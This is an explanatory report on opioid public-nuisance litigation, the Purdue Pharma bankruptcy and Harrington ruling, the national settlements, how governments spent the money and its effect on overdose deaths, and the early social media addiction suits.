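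In Maryland, the county would have lost whether or not the sales followed the rules. If they did, Booth reasoned, legislators had already decided that the benefits of such sales outweighed the harm, and if they didn't, the agencies that enforce the rules should deal with it. The first argument is persuasive, but the second assumes that the agencies do their job, and the DEA's failure to use its own shipment data is a reason to doubt that. Killough added that a company may know things about its product that the regulator never had a chance to consider.

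Maryland's court applied the same reasoning to climate change the next day. It dismissed suits by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County against 26 oil and gas companies, mainly because federal law already governs emissions. According to the Office of the State Reporter's *Amicus Curiarum* (2026), the court said it would have refused to extend nuisance law even if the public had a right to be free from the effects of climate change. So in Maryland, heavy regulation alone seems to be a defense against public nuisance claims.

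Andrews also objected that suits over marketing punish companies for speech, under a standard so vague that nobody can tell in advance which advertisement or scientific statement will count as a nuisance. The Oklahoma trial judge had treated all of Johnson & Johnson's statements as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely, and the state's supreme court reversed the judgment without deciding whether that was right. The objection has some force where a suit is based on a company's lobbying or its position in a real scientific dispute. It is much weaker against the core of the opioid cases because, as Andrews accepts, the First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech.

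### How much causation is enough?

Faber had also found that doctors who prescribed too much, pharmacists who filled the prescriptions, and people who diverted the pills broke the causal chain between the distributors and the harm. The distributors had some good evidence for this. Most doctors prescribed in good faith after the medical standard for treating pain had changed, and Faber found no evidence that distributors had helped change it.

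Keenan held that the trial judge had used the wrong test. In West Virginia, someone else's act excuses a careless company only if the company proves that the act was independent of the company's carelessness and was the sole proximate cause of the harm. An act the company could reasonably have foreseen does not excuse it.

The evidence about doctors shows why the test matters. In some years, the top 1 percent of prescribers in Cabell County prescribed more than 40 percent of the opioid pills. One of them, Deleno Webb, prescribed over 14 million pills between 1997 and 2017, or more than 1,800 a day. He and another heavy prescriber, Philip Fisher, eventually lost their medical licenses. The distributors never dealt with either man directly, but an expert testified that they could have identified such doctors from data available to them, and one pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list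 that named both men. If the distributors could see what Webb was doing, his prescriptions were arguably foreseeable.

Keenan told the trial court to reconsider whether the distributors' rising limits had let suspicious orders through, and how that had interacted with what the doctors and pharmacies did. She did not find that the distributors had caused the epidemic.

In the San Francisco case, the judge found Walgreens liable for "substantially contributing" to the city's opioid epidemic. This looser test matters when dozens of companies supplied the same pills, because each can argue that patients would have got the drugs from someone else.

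### Does paying for treatment count as abatement?

A court abates a blocked road by ordering the defendant to unblock it. But people stay addicted to opioids after the shipments stop, so Huntington and Cabell County's $2.5 billion abatement plan included treatment centers, drug courts, counseling and job training. Judge Faber called this in effect a claim for damages, and ruled that abatement could only restrict the distributors' future conduct.

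Keenan disagreed, relying on a West Virginia case about a business that had left arsenic in the soil. The nuisance there continued after the dumping stopped, because the arsenic still endangered people, and it would end only when somebody paid to remove the waste. By the same logic, a distributor might have to pay to deal with addiction it had helped to cause. The analogy works well for treating people who are already addicted but is less convincing for job training. Keenan told the trial court to check that every part of the plan would help abate the nuisance, and said it could strike out parts or reduce the sum.

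Courts in the other two states gave more weight to history. Oklahoma's supreme court found no case in 100 years in which the state had collected money from a defendant to deal with social problems caused by a nuisance. Booth found that Maryland governments had only been able to prosecute a public nuisance or get an order to stop it. She also found no evidence that even the English Crown could sue for damages on the public's behalf. She seems right about the history of damages, but Anne Arundel County had also asked for abatement, and history is less clear about whether an order to end a nuisance can include the cost of ending it.

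Conduit Street's *Deep Dive* (2026), published by Maryland's association of counties, concluded that the court's majority had effectively barred public nuisance claims of this type. The ruling concerned pharmacies and benefit managers, but a month later the same court relied on it to vacate Baltimore's judgment against two distributors.

### Why did companies pay when the law was so uncertain?

Most of the opioid suits never reached an appeals court. Companies settled them in national deals that could be worth more than $50 billion, Newsday reported, but the cases that went to trial showed no decisive trend. The companies agreed to pay this much even though the law may not recognize a public nuisance claim over opioids.

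Oklahoma's case shows the risk that the companies feared. Before trial, Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. Johnson & Johnson went to trial, and the judge ordered it to pay $572 million, which he cut to $465 million after finding a calculation error. According to Kendrick, the state then argued on appeal that the right figure was 20 times as much, so Johnson & Johnson could have owed anywhere from nothing to more than $9 billion. It ended up owing nothing because Oklahoma law did not allow the claim. Purdue and Teva had paid to settle that claim, but they couldn't have known in 2019 that it would fail.

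The number of suits made this risk much worse. A company that won 90 percent of 3,000 suits would still owe $15 billion if it lost an average of $50 million in each of the others. Some plaintiffs also asked for joint and several liability, which would let them collect the whole sum from any one defendant, including the share owed by a bankrupt company.

A win in one state didn't protect defendants from liability in another. Six months after Johnson & Johnson won in Oklahoma, a West Virginia judge declined to follow that decision. Only a settlement could resolve the claims of thousands of governments at once.

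Governments had reasons to settle too, and for most of them a smaller but certain payment was probably the better choice. More than 80 opioid suits went before a special panel of West Virginia state judges, and by 2023 the parties had resolved them, mostly through settlements. Huntington and Cabell County sued in 2017 and took the three distributors to trial. After 70 witnesses and a 184-page ruling against the plaintiffs, they had won nothing from those companies by October 2025 except the right to continue the case. Baltimore won at trial but then lost its judgment.

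### Should courts be deciding this at all?

Scholars disagree about whether the opioid claims were a normal use of public nuisance or something courts made up. Kendrick thinks they were fairly normal. A list of common nuisances from the 1660s included apothecaries and butchers who sold products unfit for consumption, and William Blackstone's list of 1769 included making and selling fireworks. Booth argued that the apothecaries were different because they sold bad medicine, whereas prescription opioids can be necessary for treating pain.

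Besides old lists, Kendrick's theory relies on the duties tort law already imposes on people who create a risk, even if they have not yet hurt anyone. She argues that a company whose product endangers the public as a whole should have a similar duty to the public, and that the remedy can include money for abatement and for harm already done. She admits that public nuisance developed when there was hardly any regulation and is not the ideal tool today. Courts should therefore ask in each case whether a suit would support or undermine regulators.

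Zipursky thinks the claims fail earlier, because the opioid companies did not interfere with a public right. He objects to after-the-fact regulation only at the next step, when he asks whether a judge may reshape public nuisance to make the companies pay. He says that even a judge who takes the consequences seriously may not, because the power to develop tort law does not extend that far.

They disagree partly about how much the old definition already covers. If Kendrick is right that selling dangerous products has long counted as a public nuisance, judges don't need to change the definition. History gives her some support on products but less on large payments to governments, which made the opioid suits so powerful.

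Maury (2026), in *When Products Interfere*, tries to answer the complaint that the public nuisance claim has no clear limit. He would focus less on what counts as a public right and more on whether a company interfered unreasonably. He identifies three forms of interference in earlier product cases and judges each by both its consequences and principles of right and wrong. This approach would emphasize facts like AmerisourceBergen's warnings to pharmacies, which distinguish that company from a restaurant chain better than any definition of a public right does. But it won't persuade a court that shares Zipursky's view, because that court would dismiss the case before considering whether the interference was unreasonable.

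Several state legislatures have settled the question for their own states. Montana redefined public nuisance in 2025 to exclude claims about the design, manufacture, sale or marketing of products, according to Dechert's *States Consider Options To Curtail Public Nuisance Suits* (2026). Andrews also lists new limits in Utah and in Kansas, where legislators overrode the governor's veto in April 2026. An Indiana bill would instead have let only the state and its agencies sue, excluding the cities, counties and school districts that bring most of these cases.

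Maryland's legislature has passed two laws that allow the damages the state's supreme court would not, though neither covers opioids. A 2024 law lets the state, its counties and Baltimore sue gun companies for public nuisance and claim compensatory and punitive damages. A 2025 law, passed after the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, created a similar claim against carriers that damage public infrastructure badly enough to close it.

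## What happened to Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family in bankruptcy?

Purdue left the public nuisance litigation early by filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in September 2019, when about 2,600 suits were pending against it. Chapter 11 lets a business keep operating while it works out what to pay its creditors. Purdue filed because of the lawsuits. It had no loans or bonds to repay, according to *Purdue Pharma*, a summary of the case on the bankruptcy blog ElevenFlo.

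### What bankruptcy does to a mass tort

Suppose a company has $100 million, and 1,000 people each have a good claim against it for $1 million. Outside bankruptcy, the first 100 to win could leave the other 900 with nothing, so everyone has a reason to rush. Bankruptcy could instead give all 1,000 people $100,000 each. Justice Kavanaugh (2024) explained how bankruptcy does this in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*, the case that took Purdue's bankruptcy to the Supreme Court.

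As soon as a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts the lawsuits against it, and everyone with a claim must bring it to the same court. Purdue's bankruptcy drew more than 600,000 claims, probably a record. The company and its creditors negotiate a plan for dividing the assets, and each class of creditors votes on it. A class accepts the plan if more than half of its voters, holding at least two-thirds of the money claimed, vote yes. Once the judge confirms the plan, it binds even creditors who voted no or didn't vote, and it generally wipes out the company's old debts.

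A judge overseeing multidistrict litigation (MDL) cannot impose a settlement on people who refuse it. Bankruptcy offered Purdue a way to deal with all of its opponents at once, including cities and counties that had not yet sued. In return, a bankrupt company has to give up nearly everything it owns.

The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy themselves, but almost immediately after Purdue filed, the bankruptcy court granted the company's request to temporarily bar many opioid suits against them too. The court extended that order many times, and it lasted until May 2026.

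### The money the owners took out

By 2019 much of Purdue's wealth had gone to its owners, the Sackler family. Before Purdue's 2007 guilty plea, the company paid the Sacklers less than 15 percent of its revenue each year. Afterwards they took as much as 70 percent, in what one family member called a "milking" program, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024). Between 2008 and 2016 they withdrew about $11 billion, which reduced Purdue's assets by 75 percent. Much of the money went to overseas trusts and family companies.

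Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* that nearly half of the family's payouts from the company went to taxes the Sacklers paid on its behalf. Even so, a congressional committee estimated in 2021 that the family was worth $11 billion.

A bankrupt company can sue to recover fraudulent transfers, which include payments that owners took to keep money away from creditors. That claim belongs to the company, so a bankruptcy plan can settle it for everyone. But a widow who says that Richard Sackler personally deceived her husband's doctor has her own claim against him. The Supreme Court had to decide whether Purdue's plan could take away claims like hers.

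### The guilty plea and the first plan

Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three federal felony charges covering fraud, drug-law violations and illegal kickbacks. Prosecutors did not charge any of the Sacklers.

Purdue's plea agreement included a $2 billion forfeiture that ranked ahead of the victims' claims. Purdue on its own was worth only about $1.8 billion, so the federal government could have taken all of it. But prosecutors agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for money Purdue distributed to state, local and tribal governments under a bankruptcy plan. The credit gave the other creditors a strong reason to agree on a plan.

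The plan the bankruptcy court approved in September 2021 would have turned Purdue into a company working for the public benefit. The Sacklers would have paid $4.325 billion over about a decade. In exchange, they would have received a third-party release, a provision that protects people who are not bankrupt from being sued. The release covered present and future opioid claims, including fraud claims, and protected hundreds or even thousands of relatives and family entities. Claimants would have lost those claims whether or not they agreed.

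More than 95 percent of the creditors who voted supported the plan, but fewer than 20 percent of those eligible voted. Some victims who objected wanted a public jury trial, as some Boeing families did.

A district judge threw out the plan in December 2021, ruling that bankruptcy law did not allow the release. Eight states and the District of Columbia were among the objectors, and the Sacklers won them over by raising their offer to between $5.5 billion and $6 billion, up from an initial $3 billion in 2019. A federal appeals court approved the release in May 2023, but the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees the bankruptcy system, took the case to the Supreme Court.

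### *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*

The Supreme Court rejected the release in June 2024 by five votes to four, with Justice Neil Gorsuch writing for the majority. The vote crossed the usual ideological lines. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal, joined Gorsuch, while Chief Justice John Roberts joined the dissent with the other two liberal justices.

The bankruptcy code lists five kinds of terms that a Chapter 11 plan may include, such as selling the company's property or settling its own legal claims. It then allows "any other appropriate provision" that doesn't conflict with the rest of the code. Purdue's lawyers argued that releasing the Sacklers was such a provision. Gorsuch replied that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like the items before it. If a law applies to cars, trucks, motorcycles "or any other vehicles", it probably covers buses but not submarines.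 All five listed terms concern the bankrupt company's rights and duties, so the last phrase could not give a court power over claims between a victim and a Sackler.

He also pointed out that a bankrupt person generally has to hand over virtually everything to escape debts, and still can't escape those for fraud or deliberate injury. The Sacklers were offering only part of their fortune and would have escaped even fraud claims. Congress had explicitly allowed releases of this kind in asbestos bankruptcies, which suggested that it had not allowed them in other bankruptcies.

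Kavanaugh thought the word "appropriate" was broad enough to allow such releases. Courts had approved them for decades, including in the bankruptcies of the Boy Scouts and the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a dangerous contraceptive device. Purdue had promised in 2004 to cover its directors' legal costs and liabilities, so a large verdict against the Sacklers might have been paid from money meant for Purdue's other creditors. The majority noted that this promise would not apply if a court found that the Sacklers had acted in bad faith.

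His main warning was that there was no good reason to think the Sacklers would contribute their money without the release. That money would roughly quadruple what Purdue could pay. The bankruptcy court had found that suits against the family faced serious legal obstacles and that any winner might struggle to collect from foreign trusts. Without the plan, he wrote, each victim would hold the equivalent of "a lottery ticket". The US Trustee, by contrast, argued that the family would still pay a lot for "97.5 percent peace", even if it might not get complete protection.

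*Harrington* binds every U.S. bankruptcy court, but the majority left some important questions open, including what counts as consent. Later courts still have to decide whether someone who ignores a ballot has agreed to a release. Bankruptcy judges were still grappling with the ruling in September 2026, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

### The replacement plan

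Mediators reported a new deal in January 2025, after six months of talks. Judge Sean Lane approved the resulting plan that November, and it took effect on May 1, 2026.

| | First plan, as revised | Plan in force since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sacklers pay | $5.5–6 billion | $6.5–7 billion |
| Total for creditors | About $7 billion | About $7.4 billion |
| Set aside for individuals | $700–750 million | Up to $865 million |
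| Who loses the right to sue the Sacklers | Everyone | Only those who agree |

The Sacklers have 15 years to pay. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026) gives the early schedule: more than $1.5 billion at once, about $500 million in each of the next two years, and $400 million in 2029. That leaves at least $3.6 billion for the following 12 years. Purdue paid about $900 million on the first day. Creditors could get another $500 million, depending on what the Sacklers' foreign drug companies sell for, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, which represented Purdue.

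Most of the money goes to governments for treating and preventing addiction. California expects more than $440 million. Hartford Business Journal's *Purdue Pharma dissolved as $7.4B opioid settlement takes effect* reported that Connecticut, where Purdue had its headquarters, expects about $64 million.

Individuals get at most about 12 percent of the total. If 100,000 people qualified, the average would be $8,650 before legal fees. Claimants must have filed on time and show that they took a qualifying opioid prescribed to them before Purdue went bankrupt. That excludes people who took only pills they got from friends or relatives. Still, Mulvihill noted that the other major opioid settlements pay individual victims nothing.

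Purdue no longer exists. Its drug business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, a company owned by a nonprofit foundation. Knoa can still sell opioids but can't market them, and an independent monitor checks how it handles them. Knoa must also use its proceeds to fight the opioid crisis, for instance by developing drugs that reverse overdoses. The Sacklers have no stake in Knoa and may not sell opioids in the United States.

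Purdue and the Sacklers must also make more than 30 million documents public. The opioid plaintiffs did much better on disclosure than the Boeing families, whose 2021 agreement ended the search for evidence about fault.

### What happens to people who refuse

The new plan splits the Sacklers' payments into two parts. One part settles Purdue's own claims against the family, including those over the money the family withdrew from the company, and all creditors with valid claims can share in it. The other part goes only to creditors who agreed to give up their own claims against the Sacklers. Creditors had until March 1, 2026, to agree, and anyone who did nothing kept the right to sue. Creditors could vote for the plan without giving up these claims.

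People who refuse to give up their right to sue the Sacklers get less money, and Purdue's representatives may contest their claims before they receive anything. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation of the Eighteenth Amended Joint Chapter 11* (2025) also describes a term that lets the Sacklers subtract certain costs of defending against these people's lawsuits from what they owe under the settlement. If they spent $20 million fighting one such suit, the other creditors could receive up to $20 million less.

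The right to sue is probably worth little to a single patient. She would face most of the obstacles that defeated patients before 2007, and she would also have to prove that a particular Sackler personally did something wrong. The states were in a much better position to sue, but all of them signed the settlement except Oklahoma, which had settled with Purdue separately in 2019.

### Was the dissent right?

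Kavanaugh's prediction was wrong, and the US Trustee's was much closer. The Sacklers paid without a compulsory release and agreed to pay about $1 billion more than before.

But the gain is smaller than it looks, because the case delayed payment by up to three years. At 5 percent interest, $5.5–6 billion in 2023 would have grown to about $6.4–6.9 billion by 2026, which is almost what the Sacklers agreed to pay. At the same rate, the $700–750 million for individuals would have grown to about $810–870 million. This comparison is rough because both plans spread the family's payments over many years, but it suggests that victims as a group ended up about as well off financially as they would have been under the earlier plan. They did clearly gain a choice about whether to give up their claims.

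The result also depended on unusual facts. The Sacklers were very rich and faced thousands of lawsuits, and a few dozen attorneys general could give them most of the legal protection they wanted. Kavanaugh's warning might well come true in a bankruptcy where the owners had less money or where thousands of individuals held most of the claims.

### Where the case stands in late 2026

The order protecting the Sacklers ended on the day the plan took effect. Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026) confirmed that anyone who had not agreed to the release could now sue them. Some claimants without lawyers had objected to the plan, but Lane overruled them. ElevenFlo reported that appeals were still pending after the plan took effect, and that some appellants argued the new releases still violated *Harrington*.

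In October 2026, Richard Sackler and his wife, Lin Gao, tried to stop the sale of their mansion in Greenwich, Connecticut, which is meant to help fund the settlement. Lane turned them down and did not rule out evicting them, according to *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026).

### Mallinckrodt and Endo

Two other opioid makers went bankrupt, and their creditors fared worse. Mallinckrodt, a large producer of generic opioids, filed in 2020 and left bankruptcy in 2022 after promising $1.725 billion to opioid claimants over eight years. It paid the first $450 million, then ran short of money and filed again in 2023. The claimants accepted a final payment of $250 million in place of the remaining $1.275 billion, which brought their total to about 40 percent of what Mallinckrodt had promised.

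Endo, which sold the painkillers Percocet and Opana, agreed in 2022 to pay state and local governments up to $450 million over ten years as part of its own bankruptcy. It later paid them early at a discount, for a total of roughly $275 million. This cut was milder than Mallinckrodt's because money today is worth more than the same sum spread over a decade, and early payment removed the risk that Endo would default.

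Both companies owed billions of dollars to lenders and bondholders, who competed with opioid claimants for the same assets. Purdue had no such debt. Its owners had also taken billions out of the company and could be made to return some of it, whereas investors in a public company are rarely liable for what it did. Claimants against a bankrupt public company, including any AI developer that could not pay for the harm it caused, would probably be in a position more like that of Mallinckrodt's creditors than Purdue's.

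## What did the opioid settlements achieve?

Most of the opioid money comes from companies that never went bankrupt. In the largest agreement, reached in 2021, Johnson & Johnson and the three big distributors (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle with state and local governments. The deal took effect in April 2022. None of the four companies admitted wrongdoing, according to Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson, drug distributors finalize $26B opioid settlement*.

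### The $26 billion deal

The distributors have 18 years to pay up to $21 billion, and Johnson & Johnson has at most nine years to pay up to $5 billion, according to National Opioid Settlement's *Executive Summary* (2022), the official outline of the deal. Because the payments are spread out, the deal costs the companies less than these totals suggest. Assuming equal yearly installments and 5 percent interest, the distributors' $21 billion would have been worth about $14 billion at the start. Investors had expected a deal, and Daily Maverick reported that shares in all four companies rose slightly on the day of the announcement.

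After an appeals court rejected Judge Polster's negotiation class, the negotiators relied on financial incentives to bring in cities and counties. Each state and local government could choose whether to join, and the companies could withdraw if too few did. About half of the abatement money was incentive payments that grew with participation. For a state eligible for up to $200 million, roughly $100 million could depend on how many of its cities and counties signed. A county that held out to pursue its own suit could cost its neighbors money, which gave attorneys general a good reason to pressure it to join. Mulvihill reported in February 2022 that nearly every state had joined.

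The states divided the money by a formula based on each state's population and the severity of its opioid crisis, measured by overdose deaths, the number of residents with addictions and the quantity of opioids sold. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Receipt of Opioid Settlement Funds and Reductions*, found that worse-hit states did get more. For each additional opioid death per 100,000 residents in earlier years, a state received about 87 cents more per resident in 2022 and 2023.

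At least 85 percent of the money that goes directly to governments must pay for abatement, mostly future work on treatment and prevention. Private lawyers get less than 10 percent of the total and must apply to court-appointed arbiters for it. Harris County, Texas, had promised its lawyers 35 percent.

### Pharmacies, other drugmakers and McKinsey

Three pharmacy chains and two more manufacturers announced national settlements in late 2022. The table shows the most each company could have to pay, according to National Opioid Settlement (2024).

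| Company | Maximum | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three distributors together | $21 billion | 18 years |
| Walgreens | $5.52 billion | 15 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | up to 9 years |
| CVS | $4.90 billion | 10 years |
| Teva | $3.34 billion, plus naloxone or cash | 13 years |
| Walmart | $2.74 billion | up to 6 years |
| Allergan | $2.02 billion | 7 years |

The 2022 figures include legal fees and some earlier deals with particular states. Teva let each state choose between a share of $1.2 billion worth of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and a share of $240 million in cash. A settlement total could include either amount, but the cash figure is probably closer to what this term cost Teva.

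McKinsey, a consulting firm that had advised Purdue on how to sell more OxyContin, settled with most states for $573 million in 2021. In December 2024 it agreed to pay another $650 million to resolve a federal investigation.

The opioid settlements should bring in about $60 billion in total over nearly two decades, according to *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026). That is about $175 per American, or roughly $10 a year. The money is too little to replace federal funding for addiction programs, according to research cited in *The Effect of Opioid Abatement Funds on the Utilization of Medications* (Shi and Wen, 2026).

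### New rules for the companies

The settlements also restrict what the companies may do. States had judges sign these terms as consent judgments, so a court can punish a company that breaks them.

The most substantial change the settlement requires is a clearinghouse that combines the three distributors' shipment records, so that each can consider the others' sales when it looks for suspicious orders. Without one, a pharmacy that reached its limit with McKesson could order more pills from Cardinal Health, and neither company would know the total. The distributors will still catch few suspicious orders, though, if their limits are as generous as AmerisourceBergen's were in West Virginia.

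Johnson & Johnson promised not to market or sell opioids for ten years, but it had already stopped marketing them in 2015 and selling them in 2020. Its promise not to lobby on prescription opioids probably mattered more. Teva and Allergan must not promote opioids, give money to outside groups or reward employees for selling more of the drugs. The pharmacy chains must watch for problem prescribers and for prescriptions with signs of misuse.

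The litigation also made a great deal of evidence public. The University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University run the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, which holds millions of internal company records, including McKinsey's records of its work for Purdue.

### How governments spent the money

The 85 percent rule was a response to how states spent their tobacco settlement money. In 1998 the big cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, with few limits on how the states could use it. Many states filled budget gaps or built unrelated infrastructure, and less than 3 percent of the money went to helping smokers quit, according to Shi and Wen. But cigarette makers raised prices to cover the payments, which discouraged smoking however the states spent the money. The opioid settlements had no comparable effect. Tobacco payments also continue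 for as long as the companies sell cigarettes, whereas opioid payments are temporary and heaviest in the early years, according to R Street Institute's *What Opioid Settlement Recipients Can Learn from Tobacco Settlement Spending*.

The most complete record of opioid settlement spending comes from KFF Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, which works with Johns Hopkins researchers and Shatterproof, an addiction charity. They request public records, search government websites and sort each use into categories such as treatment or prevention. For 2022 and 2023, they found that governments had received more than $6 billion and had spent or committed about a third of it. For 2025, they counted about $3.7 billion spent or committed. Their lists miss some spending because public reporting has large gaps.

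Pattani reported that large amounts went to treatment and recovery housing, but she also found some odd purchases. Camden, New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting, and Carmel, Indiana, spent $130,000 on surveillance cameras. In West Virginia, the city of Mullens spent at least $84,000 on insurance, utilities and other routine bills, and Gilmer County spent $36,200 on a pickleball court. Together these examples come to about $400,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the year's total.

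Other questionable uses were larger. Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20 percent of its settlement money, and they spent millions of dollars on police gear and technology, according to *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026). At least nine West Virginia counties together spent more than $3.5 million on jail bills, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid settlement funds misused nationwide*.

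Some governments spent none of their settlement money. New Mexico's state auditor found in 2026 that about half of the state's counties and most of its municipalities had not used any of their share of $110 million. Boyd (2026) reported in *NM cities slow to spend $110M in opioid settlement funds* that a shortage of treatment providers was one of the main reasons.

It is harder to detect when governments use settlement money to replace their own. Suppose a county already spends $1 million a year on addiction treatment. It receives $1 million from the settlements, spends all of it on treatment, and moves its own $1 million to road repairs. The county could truthfully report that it spent all its settlement money on treatment, but nobody would get any extra treatment. Shi and Wen count only 13 states, plus Washington, DC, that have rules against this, and even those rules are hard to enforce.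 New Jersey has such a rule, but *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) reports that the city of New Brunswick told the state that $520,000 it had spent on "homeless services" was for "budgetary offsets and allocations". *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a 2026 dispute in Washington, DC, over whether settlement money should pay for existing programs.

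Enforcement is weak partly because the settlements mostly suggest how to spend the money instead of requiring particular uses, and because several bodies in each state share control of it. Local officials, who often know little about addiction policy, control nearly half of the money nationwide. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) reports that New York's agencies each treated oversight as someone else's job.

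Shi and Wen tested whether the spending got more people into treatment. They compared 33 states that had put settlement money into treatment by the end of 2023 with eight states and Washington, DC, that had not, and weighted the comparison group so that its earlier trends matched those of the 33 states. Admissions to publicly funded treatment rose about 13 percent more in the states that spent the money, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The spending had no clear effect on the use of medications such as methadone and buprenorphine, the best-proven treatment.

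Spending appeared to increase the use of medication much more in places that banned replacement. But that result is fragile, because Washington, DC, was the only place in the study with a ban and no spending on treatment. The study also treated all spending as the same, so Iowa's $53,000 counted as much as New York's $44 million. When Shi and Wen used dollar amounts instead, they found no significant effects.

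### Did the settlements reduce overdose deaths?

Since the settlements began paying out, overdose deaths have fallen 40 percent from their peak, from about 112,000 in the year to August 2023 to about 67,000 in the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, 2026). The table lists these figures with the main dates in the litigation. The counts for 2024 and 2025 come from CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), and the 2017 figure comes from Pain News Network's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Down Significantly*.

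| Date | Prescribing and deaths | Litigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Opioid prescriptions peak at about 255 million a year | Main wave of government suits still two years away |
| 2017 | Deaths involving prescription opioids peak at 17,029 | Federal MDL begins |
| 2020 | Prescriptions down to about 142 million | National deals still under negotiation |
| 2022 | All overdose deaths near their peak | $26 billion deal takes effect |
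| Year to August 2023 | All overdose deaths peak at 112,418 | Governments have spent little of the money |
| 2024 | 81,313 deaths | Payments continue |
| 2025 | 69,973 deaths | Governments spend or commit $3.7 billion |

Most of the fall in prescribing happened before 2022, so the settlements can't explain it. Earlier lawsuits and Purdue's 2007 guilty plea may have made some doctors more careful, but so did new medical guidelines and state limits on prescriptions. Deaths also did not fall at first when prescribing did. Around 2011 the epidemic began to shift from pills to heroin, and later to illicit fentanyl. Some experts think reduced prescribing and pills that were harder to abuse contributed to the shift, according to SHADAC, a health-data center at the University of Minnesota. Illicit fentanyl now causes most opioid deaths, so rules for licensed distributors and pharmacies can do little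 to prevent them directly.

The money could still have saved lives by paying for naloxone and treatment. McBain and colleagues found that each extra dollar per resident was associated with a 2.46 percent larger decline in opioid deaths in 2023, but that is implausibly large as an effect of the money. At that rate, the roughly $18 per resident that states received in 2022 and 2023 would have cut 2023's deaths by more than a third, even though governments had spent or committed only a third of it. Fortune reported that deaths fell only slightly that year. The association more likely arose because the worst-hit states got the most money and many of them were already past their peak. Dasgupta counted 25 states where deaths had peaked by the end of 2021, before the national settlements paid anything.

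Researchers disagree about what caused the national decline in overdose deaths. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) argued that something disrupted the fentanyl trade in 2023, possibly action by the Chinese government. Their best evidence is that deaths also fell in Canada, which gets no money from the American settlements.

*Fentanyl Purity and Overdose Decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) reran that analysis region by region and found that it did not hold up well. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the purity of seized fentanyl powder doubled, yet fentanyl deaths fell in most regions. Over the longer period, deaths correlated more closely with consumer confidence than with purity, which suggests that almost anything with a steady trend after the pandemic would seem to explain them. Governments also had more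 settlement money to spend as deaths fell, so the two would correlate even if the money had prevented no deaths.

Other possible causes include wider use of naloxone and fewer new users. Brookings discusses another, that fentanyl had already killed many of the people most at risk. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has not estimated how much each cause contributed, according to Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*. One researcher told PBS News that settlement money was probably helping to pay for naloxone and treatment. That seems right, but nobody has shown how many lives the money saved.

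### The people who got little

The national settlements pay governments, not the people who took the drugs or the families of those who died. The main exception is the money for individuals in Purdue's bankruptcy, which equals at most about 1.4 percent of the $60 billion. Individuals can still sue, but suing has seldom helped them. Some private organizations negotiated their own deals. Union health funds, for example, asked Judge Polster to approve $180 million in settlements with three pharmacy chains and three drug companies, according to Law360's *Union Funds Seek Final OK For $180M In Opioid Deals*.

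People who defend paying governments usually argue that public programs help more people. The official outline of the $26 billion deal predicted that "entire communities" would benefit. About 6.1 million Americans are addicted to opioids, and fewer than one in five get medication for it, according to Shi and Wen. Dividing the whole $60 billion among them would give each person less than $10,000, spread over nearly two decades, and leave nothing for bereaved families. Public programs can also treat people who become addicted later.

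Connecticut, for example, put $58.6 million of settlement money into a housing program that provides rental vouchers and case managers for people with a verified addiction. Jason Fazekas, who had been addicted to heroin for decades and had slept in stairwells, moved into his own apartment through the program in September 2026.

But this defense works only if governments spend the money well, and it offers nothing to a mother whose son died in 2010. Elizabeth Burke Beaty, who runs a recovery center in New Jersey, told Pattani that the people "who've lost everything" should decide where the money goes.

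## Did the opioid approach work against social media companies?

Thousands of families, school districts and governments have sued the owners of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the companies designed their apps to keep children hooked. These suits are the first full test of the opioid method on technology companies. So far it has worked fairly well, especially for the states. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay a total of about $12 billion to most of the states. But the main victory on public nuisance is a ruling by one trial judge in New Mexico, which no other court has to follow.

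### What the plaintiffs borrowed

The federal cases have been in Judge Gonzalez Rogers's MDL since 2022. California gathered its own state-court cases before a judge in Los Angeles. School districts, much like the counties in the opioid litigation, sued over the cost of dealing with other people's injuries. Some of the lawyers had also worked on the opioid cases. Motley Rice, the firm of the opioid lawyer Joe Rice, represented New Mexico. Mark Lanier, who won the first Los Angeles trial, had tried the Ohio counties' case against the pharmacy chains.

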